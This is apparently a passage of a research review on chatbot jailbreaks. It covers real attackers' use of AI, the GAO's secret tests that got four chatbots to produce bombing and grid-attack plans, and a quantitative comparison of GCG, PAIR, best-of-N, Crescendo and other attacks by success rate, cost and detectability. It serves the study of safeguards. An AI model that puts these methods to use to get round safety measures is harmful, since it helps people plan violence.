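Police sometimes find misuse that companies missed, but usually after someone has been hurt. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes two attacks from 2025. Investigators' logs showed that the man behind the January explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives and evading the police. In Finland, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto with a chatbot before attacking a school in May. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada also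 used AI to plan mass shootings.

These cases show that people planning violence use chatbots. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because a chatbot may answer some of a planner's questions or edit an angry essay without a jailbreak. The cases also come only from attacks serious enough for police to search the attacker's devices or accounts, so they leave out anyone who got dangerous advice and did nothing with it.

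### Attackers who don't need a jailbreak

Some attackers avoid the leading companies' safeguards by using a different model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published on November 24, 2026. The agency said that attacks using AI agents to run hacking software originally meant for security testing had increased sharply since September. It said these attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

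Open models and resold access help an attacker in different ways. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals and then doesn't need a jailbreak. The main drawback is that the model may be less capable.

A reseller gives the buyer access to a company's model through somebody else's account. The buyer may still need a jailbreak to get past the model's training and classifiers. But if the company closes the account, the buyer can pay for another, so resold access makes bans less effective.

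The British agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools offered no new capability. The tools gave them speed, scale and persistence at a lower price. Jailbreaks that work by quantity have the same appeal, since they don't require a clever new idea either.

Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models because Anthropic can't monitor their use. Threat reports would then overrepresent people who were careless or couldn't run a model themselves. No company's report can correct for this, because nobody receives a record of what a downloaded model does on a private computer.

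The British agency hears from organisations that were attacked, so it can learn about misuse that no AI company saw. But victims are less likely than AI companies to know how the attacker got the model to cooperate. Even a careful investigation of a break-in may show that an AI agent was involved without showing which model it used or whether anyone had to jailbreak it.

### Tests by people playing the attacker

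In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The testers were federal investigators posing as ordinary users, according to Meyer (2026) in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools.

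All four chatbots produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18. Two of the plans involved explosives and two the electrical grid, and each took less than 12 hours. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so an actual beginner might need longer.

The investigators randomly assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios and tested each one once. The approach worked in all four tests, which is worrying, but so few tests leave a lot of uncertainty about how often it would work. If the tests were independent and had the same chance of success, that chance could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. GAO has not disclosed which chatbot gave which answers, so readers can't use the test to rank them.

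#### How the investigators got past the safeguards

The safeguards on all four services reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, depending on the case. GAO reports that its investigators overcame them with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". It has sensibly withheld the prompts for safety reasons, so we can't tell whether the investigators escalated gradually, repeated themselves or relied mainly on a false story.

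*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. This may indicate how GAO ran its tests, or it may be a general remark. Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the findings.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh of GAO recalled a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. The company had counted about a third of the results as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful.

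It isn't clear whether all 300 prompts went to that company's chatbot. If they did, and the test lasted close to 12 hours, the investigators sent one every two or three minutes, which a person could do by hand. The mixed results also look more like one or more long conversations, with many ordinary questions along the way, than like best-of-N, where the program sends the same harmful request every time.

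The company's count has no category for harmful answers, although Walsh says GAO got the information it wanted. Harmful answers may have been too few to show up in the company's rough division into thirds, or the company may have classed the useful answers as benign because each one looked harmless alone. The second explanation would fit a plan that the investigators assembled from separate pieces, but the published details don't show which is correct.

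GAO's investigators kept going after about a hundred refusals. A person who is refused can ask something else, so refusing has limited value unless the company also acts on the pattern of requests. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one service locked GAO's account only after providing the information. Another erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake.

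#### Whether the plans were any good

GAO checked the plans more thoroughly than most jailbreak researchers check their results. Its staff did research, visited sites and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander. FedScoop reports that the experts confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect. The plans still contained mistakes. Mascaro mentions roads in the wrong places and high walls that would have blocked the view of a target.

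The companies' strongest criticism was that the test had no control group, so it couldn't show whether someone could find the same material with a search engine. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but argues that the chatbots pulled it together in hours instead of weeks or months. To test this, GAO could have given the same task to a second group who had only a search engine, then asked experts to grade both sets of plans without knowing which was which. Without that comparison, we know that the chatbots helped but not how much time they saved.

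Some of the other objections are weaker. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, and that it applies different moderation rules to such accounts because they carry less risk. But an attacker could also buy such an account. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. They may well have, but only a new test could show whether the improvements are enough.

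GAO's 12 hours also can't be compared directly with the UK AI Security Institute's times for universal jailbreaks, because GAO's investigators needed only one plan and could use a method that worked only once.

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran another test in which testers posed as attackers. According to ASIS, the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that most of the chatbots gave guidance on weapons, tactics and choosing targets, and that a user could go from a vague impulse to a more detailed plan within minutes. Ahmed thought the chatbots should have refused the requests immediately, which suggests that the testers didn't disguise them heavily.

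#### What a test can't reproduce

Testers who play the attacker know they won't be arrested, and they stop once they have the answer. A real attacker might be more patient because the goal matters more, or might give up at the first warning for fear that the company will call the police. Testers also choose the scenarios. GAO picked bombs and the power grid because the harm would be severe, but someone who wanted to run a romance scam might meet much less resistance.

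Unlike the other evidence, secret tests use conversations that the testers know are harmful, so they can see how many the company acted on. Four tests are too few to estimate that share, and a company may flag an account without telling its owner. But if a company agreed to 100 secret tests and its staff caught 20, the same staff catching 800 real cases that year would suggest, as a reasonable first guess, about 4,000 cases in total, with 3,200 unnoticed. The estimate would be too low if real attackers were better at hiding than the testers.

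## Whether "simple" and "optimized" are the right categories

The labels "simple" and "optimized" are useful to a company defending a chatbot if they help it work out which attacks to expect and from whom.

### What the two classes get right

The labels at first fairly described who could build an attack. In 2023, anyone with a chat account could write a role-play prompt, while building GCG required knowledge of machine learning, a copy of a model's weights and a lot of computing power. Developers could reasonably expect role-play prompts from the public and strange suffixes from researchers.

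Creo and colleagues found that the jailbreaks in records of ordinary users were about as complex as normal conversations. We would expect a larger difference from their comparison of breaking a system to robbing a bank, which should be far more complicated than making a withdrawal.

The labels also give some indication of what an attack looks like. Zhou and colleagues recorded which of 20 features each of their 43 attacks had, then looked for features that tend to occur together. Attacks that use white-box access to steer the start of a reply, as GCG does, tended to contain garbled text (r = 0.57) and rarely targeted closed models (r = −0.53). Both correlations remained significant after correction for 99 comparisons. A filter for nonsensical text therefore has a good chance of catching a gradient-based attack.

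### Where they break down

Best-of-N and Crescendo both fit poorly into the categories "simple" and "optimized". Hughes and colleagues write that best-of-N "does not require optimization", since the program never refines a prompt, but it still searches through thousands of them. Crescendo needs no program, but the person using it adapts every message to the model's last reply.

The appearance of the text doesn't separate simple attacks from optimized ones either. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rates the prompts from GCG and best-of-N as unnatural and those from PAIR as natural. A filter for garbled text would therefore catch GCG, which is optimized, and best-of-N, which is simple, but miss PAIR, which is also optimized.

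The bigger problem with these categories is that people can copy attacks. Someone who doesn't know what a gradient is can paste a finished GCG suffix after a question, just as others can run Crescendomation or best-of-N from published code.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* shows how an attacker could automate the choice of which published jailbreak to copy. The hypothetical attacker has a list of 70 but doesn't know which ones work on the target. A program tries one on each practice request, checks whether it succeeds, and gradually favours the jailbreaks that work best. This is a bandit algorithm, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

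After training on about 9,000 requests, the best version of the program succeeded on an average of 97% of new requests across 15 open models, with up to five jailbreaks per request. The program learns from feedback which jailbreaks to choose but never changes their wording, so the attack is partly simple and partly optimized.

The 97% overstates how much the method adds, because the models answered about 44% of the test requests without a jailbreak. In a small test on Grok, a closed model, the attack succeeded 21% of the time. The attacker had practised on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model anyone can query without being banned.

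### Degrees of optimization

It makes more sense to classify jailbreaks by how much each attempt uses the results of earlier ones. Best-of-N sampling checks whether each attempt succeeded only to decide when to stop, so earlier replies don't improve the next prompt.

PAIR gets more information from its attempts, because a reply that partly complies can help its attacker model choose what to try next. GCG gets the most information per step, because the gradients estimate how every possible replacement in the suffix would affect the model's answer. But each GCG step also includes a small best-of-N search, in which the program tests a batch of replacements and keeps the best one.

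Feedback can save many attempts. Suppose someone has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000. If they are told only whether each guess is right, they will need about 500 guesses on average. If they are also told whether the number is higher or lower, they never need more than ten.

#### Measuring what a reply gives away

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to measure this feedback. They write I for the information, in bits, that one reply gives the attacker about the thing they want to find out. If ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, the number of queries needed is roughly

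N ≈ log₂(1/ε) / I.

With ε = 10%, an attacker who learns 0.01 bits per reply needs about 330 queries, and one who learns 0.1 bits needs about 33.

In tests on seven models with three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, attackers who saw only the model's answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the probabilities of the answer's words as well cut the number to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

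For GCG and PAIR, doubling the information revealed by the replies roughly halved the number of queries, as the formula predicts. For a method that only paraphrased the request repeatedly, the number of queries had little to do with how much the replies revealed. This suggests a practical way to test whether an attack is optimizing, by checking whether it needs fewer queries when the model reveals more. Best-of-N presumably wouldn't, since it ignores everything in a reply except whether it was harmful.

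Kaneko and Baldwin present the formula as a strict lower limit on N, but it can't be one in general. If a single reply settled a yes-or-no question with certainty, it would carry one bit and the attacker would need one query, but the formula would give a minimum of ten for an error rate of one in a thousand. It is better treated as an approximation for replies that each reveal very little. The study groups GCG and PAIR together, so it doesn't measure which of them learns more.

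#### How far choosing the best of N can go

Research on improving chatbots gives a mathematical limit on attacks that don't use the results of earlier attempts. Developers also use best-of-N to improve chatbots, drawing N replies from a model, scoring them, and keeping the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of replies that users see, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the old one.

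To find the limit, we can give each possible reply a percentile u between 0 and 1, according to its score. A random reply is equally likely to have any percentile. The best of N replies has a percentile with density N · u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1 when N is large. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the replies that the method selects:

KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N.

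The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/N for the best of N. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. Their proof assumes that the N samples are independent draws from the same model, that there are finitely many possible replies, and that no two replies have the same score. The formula is close to exact when each possible reply is so unlikely that the N samples rarely include repeats.

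A jailbreak is far from that case because the judge gives only two scores, success and failure. Beirami and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which a model produces a good or a bad output with equal probability. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large N becomes, because the method can at most choose the good output every time.

The same reasoning works for a request that succeeds on 1% of attempts:

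| Attempts (N) | Upper limit, in nats | Actual shift if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 4.6 |

After about a thousand attempts, success is nearly certain and more attempts change nothing.

N independent attempts can't make success more than N times as likely as a single attempt. If one attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 10,000 attempts have at most a 1% chance. An attack that learns from earlier attempts can exceed this limit because it changes the kind of prompt it tries next. A person who starts with a better prompt can also exceed it, because the limit applies only to how much repetition multiplies the first prompt's chance of success.

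#### Jailbreaking as alignment in reverse

Beetham and colleagues use the same mathematics to put simple and optimized attacks on one scale. Their paper is the final version of the LIAR study that questioned how much PAIR gains from rewriting. They describe an attacker who chooses a distribution of prompts, ρ, to maximize

E[R] − β · KL(ρ, ρ₀).

Here R measures how strongly a prompt pushes the model towards the harmful answer, and ρ₀ is the distribution of prompts that an ordinary language model would write. The number β sets the penalty for departing from ordinary text. Developers solve almost the same problem when they train a model to be safe, but with a reward for safe answers in place of R.

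The best solution weights each prompt's original probability in proportion to exp(R/β). When β is large, the attacker does little more than sample ordinary text. As β approaches zero, the attacker uses only the most effective prompts. Optimization is therefore a matter of degree, and in best-of-N sampling, increasing N has much the same effect as decreasing β.

Beetham and colleagues also prove that the gap between their best-of-N attack and an ideal attacker is at most KL(ρ*, ρ₀) / (N − 1), where ρ* is the ideal attacker's distribution. A small bound doesn't mean the attack is likely to succeed. Suppose only one prompt in a million works. The divergence is then log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so with N = 1,000 the bound is about 0.014, yet a thousand random prompts have only about a 0.1% chance of including one that works. The formula makes sense if the gap measures how highly the chosen prompt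 ranks among the alternatives, since a prompt can beat 99.9% of them and still fail.

In the experiments, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote random endings for each request. Across six target models, the attack succeeded 33% of the time with one ending per request, 60% with ten and 79% with a hundred. A single GCG suffix succeeded 86% of the time but took about 15 minutes to compute, while GPT-2 wrote each ending in less than a tenth of a second. These times exclude the wait for the target's reply. Unguided sampling came close to the success rate of GCG's gradient search, at least on small and fairly old models.

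#### More learning doesn't always mean more success

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison between learning and plain repetition. It tests 11 black-box attacks with the same number of calls to the target, using 200 HarmBench requests and five models. The table shows five of the attacks, with up to 100 calls per request.

| Attack | How it chooses the next prompt | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Average of five models |
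|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | Eight fixed, handmade templates | 89.0% | 83.5% | 90.7% |
| Best-of-N | At random | 54.5% | 71.0% | 81.3% |
| PAIR | A model rewrites it after each reply | 78.5% | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, but follows several lines of rewriting | 85.0% | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| ReNeLLM | A model rewrites it and places it inside another task | 98.5% | 97.0% | 98.7% |

Handmade templates beat most of the automated attacks, using eight calls instead of a hundred. Best-of-N beat PAIR on average but did much worse than PAIR on GPT-4o. The ranking also depended on the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after a hundred.

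The large differences between models may come from how they refuse. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models' refusals are so uniform that they give little information to an attack that adapts to replies. They say this about a different attack, but it would also explain the poor results for PAIR and TAP, since an optimized attack that always gets the same refusal has no more information to use than a random one.

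The ranking may partly reflect how the attacks were tested. The researchers relied on an automatic judge, and its false alarms favour attacks that make more attempts. All the attacks that use a language model used the same small one, Qwen2.5 7B, so PAIR might do better with a stronger attacker. The best-of-N result on GPT-4o, however, is close to the figure of about 50% that Hughes and colleagues reported for 100 attempts.

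Counting only calls to the target also leaves out some of the work. ReNeLLM needed about four calls on average, but its attacker model may rewrite a prompt many times before sending it. He et al. found no attack based on a language model that was efficient in both target calls and attacker rewrites, so they built one from parts of other attacks. It rewrites the request once, then applies random changes and a code template. With 20 calls, it succeeded on 85% of requests on GPT-5. It combines a handmade attack, a random one and a computed one.

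Learning from failed attempts may help more against better-defended models. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tests an attack whose judge gives detailed feedback on each failure. On five open models, raising the budget from 10 queries to 40 increased its average success rate only from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, going from 5 queries to 40 increased it from 14% to 31%, while TAP reached 25%, so better feedback and extra queries both helped.

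### Comparing attacks by what they demand

A more useful description would cover what an attack requires of the attacker. The skill ratings in this table are rough judgements, and the other entries come from the tests described in earlier sections.

| | Role-play prompt | Best-of-N | Many-shot | Crescendo | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill to invent | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | High |
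| Skill to reuse | Copy and paste | Run a program | Low with a ready set of examples | Hold a conversation, or run a program | Copy and paste a suffix |
| Access | Chat app | API, in practice | API, for the basic version | Chat app | Weights to build, chat app to use |
| Queries to the target | One or a few | Up to 10,000 | One long one | Often under ten, plus retries | One or a few, after a long search on another model |
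| Money | Almost none | About $9 for 100 attempts on GPT-4o | The price of a very long prompt | Almost none by hand | Computing time to build, almost none to copy |
| Reliability on reuse | Good until the developer blocks it | Same prompt works again 15–46% of the time | Same examples can serve new questions | Old conversations transfer unevenly | Varies greatly between models |
| Visibility to the provider | High once the text is known | High | High, if the provider checks long prompts | Low in each message, higher across an account | Search invisible, suffix conspicuous |

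An attack can rank high on one row and low on another. GCG is the hardest to invent but among the easiest to reuse. Best-of-N is easy to understand, but it is the most exposed to bans. GCG makes by far the most queries, but the provider sees almost none of them because the search runs on the attacker's own copy of another model.

Zhou and colleagues have a similar aim and use four practical measures. The first is whether an attack sends one prompt, several in sequence or several at once, and the second is whether its text is natural or garbled. The third is whether the models it uses and targets are open or closed, and the fourth is whether a language model writes or evaluates the prompts. The 43 attacks they cover include many-shot jailbreaking, PAIR and GCG, but not best-of-N or Crescendo.

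Their measures cover access and part of what makes an attack visible. They also capture how long an attack is likely to last, which the table above leaves out. An attack that needs a language model to write its prompts may stop working if that model starts refusing, and an attacker who depends on a closed model may lose access to it.

But the measures don't include money, skill or how reliably an attack works when reused, and methods with the same yes-or-no label can differ greatly. PAIR and GCG both count as iterative, although PAIR needed about 24 queries for a success and GCG used about 256,000. Zhou and colleagues also warn that repeated queries can trigger a provider's defences. That risk applies to PAIR but not to a GCG search on a private computer.

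### Predictions for three kinds of attacker

To turn the table into predictions, we can estimate what an attacker pays for each useful answer:

cost per answer = S/M + (c + A · f/k) / p.

S is the cost of learning or building the attack, and M is the number of answers the attacker wants. Each attempt costs c, including the attacker's time, and succeeds with probability p. The provider flags a share f of attempts and closes an account after k flags. A new account costs A.

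The price of an account can matter more than anything about the attack itself. Suppose a best-of-N attempt costs one cent and works 1% of the time, while the provider flags half the attempts and closes accounts after five flags. An answer then takes about 100 attempts and uses up about ten accounts. If a new account costs $10, that comes to about $1 in fees and $100 in accounts. If accounts are free, the total is about $1.

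**A casual user** wants one answer and won't spend long learning how to get it, so S has to be close to zero. This user will probably ask plainly, reword the question a few times, try an invented excuse or a pasted prompt, and then give up.

**A persistent amateur** has time but little money, and can't easily replace a closed account. This person would probably prefer to write long conversations by hand, move between chatbots, and use any ready-made tools. Best-of-N becomes attractive only if accounts are cheap or nobody is monitoring them.

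**A funded group** may want thousands of answers, so it can spread a large S over all of them. A universal jailbreak that costs $10,000 to develop adds $10 to each of 1,000 answers. But if an open model can do the job, it is cheaper to remove that model's refusals, which brings p close to 1 and leaves no account to lose. We should therefore expect expensive jailbreaks mainly where only the best closed models are good enough.

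The two classes would predict simple attacks from the casual user and the amateur, and optimized attacks from the funded group.

The evidence on casual users fits the prediction. People copied role-play prompts from forums, and the conversations that Creo and colleagues studied were mostly in ordinary language. This doesn't show which scheme is better, because both predict it.

The closest recorded example of a persistent amateur is the US Government Accountability Office's secret test, in which investigators kept trying through about a hundred refusals. This fits the table's prediction, but the investigators were professionals playing a role, and their prompts remain secret.

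The schemes differ most on funded groups, where the evidence leans towards the table. In November 2026, Britain's cybersecurity agency attributed the rise in AI-assisted hacking to cheap open models and illegally resold access, not to cleverer jailbreaks. But it was describing attackers in general, so its warning doesn't establish what the best-funded ones do.

### Fitting the past and forecasting

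Someone who prefers the two classes could fairly object that all of this is hindsight. The table has seven rows with no fixed weights, so we could use it to explain almost anything. If the British agency had reported that state hackers were using GCG suffixes, we could have pointed out that GCG needs only one query to the target and that the provider can't see its search. "Simple" and "optimized" are cruder categories, but they lead to a prediction that could turn out wrong.

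The survey by Zhou and colleagues has the same weakness. They did test their scheme on an attack published after they had finished collecting papers. The attack disguises requests as calls to software tools and escalates over several turns. The scheme could describe it, and it fit their finding that searches tend to take several rounds. But this was a single attack, and a search that learns from replies almost has to take several rounds. They were also predicting how researchers would design an attack, not whether anyone would use it.

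A fair test would have to record predictions before the results are known. A provider could take ten newly published attacks and use each scheme to predict which ones will be most common over the following six months. It could then count them in its traffic, correcting for how easily it detects each one. There seems to be no published test of this kind, so for now the table is a set of reasonable guesses about the resources an attacker needs.

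#### Will attacks become more sophisticated?

Forecasts also depend on whether attackers are improving. Creo and colleagues think ordinary users have reached a ceiling, perhaps because of the limits of human language and thought, and that defenders can therefore catch up. Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the UK AI Security Institute, expects attacks to become more complex in areas with dedicated adversaries.

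These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. Creo and colleagues studied mainly the public, and they call the present balance "a fragile equilibrium" that researchers might upset. Their evidence about specialists is also limited, because most of the conversations they read in a sample from the hacking conferences and ShareGPT were general questions or tests of what the chatbot could do, not jailbreak attempts.

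The two views also concern different kinds of complexity. Creo and colleagues measured the text that users send, while Davies is talking about the methods that produce it. A method can become far more sophisticated while its text stays plain. The endings that GPT-2 wrote for Beetham and colleagues had a perplexity, the usual measure of how unpredictable a text is, of about 2, compared with more than 94,000 for GCG's. If attackers adopted better programs of this sort, Creo and colleagues' measures of complexity might not change at all.

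The growth that Davies expects is most likely in subjects such as biological weapons, where companies have spent the most on defences. The Institute pays its experts to keep looking for new attacks, but a criminal has little reason to develop one where an open model or an old trick is good enough.
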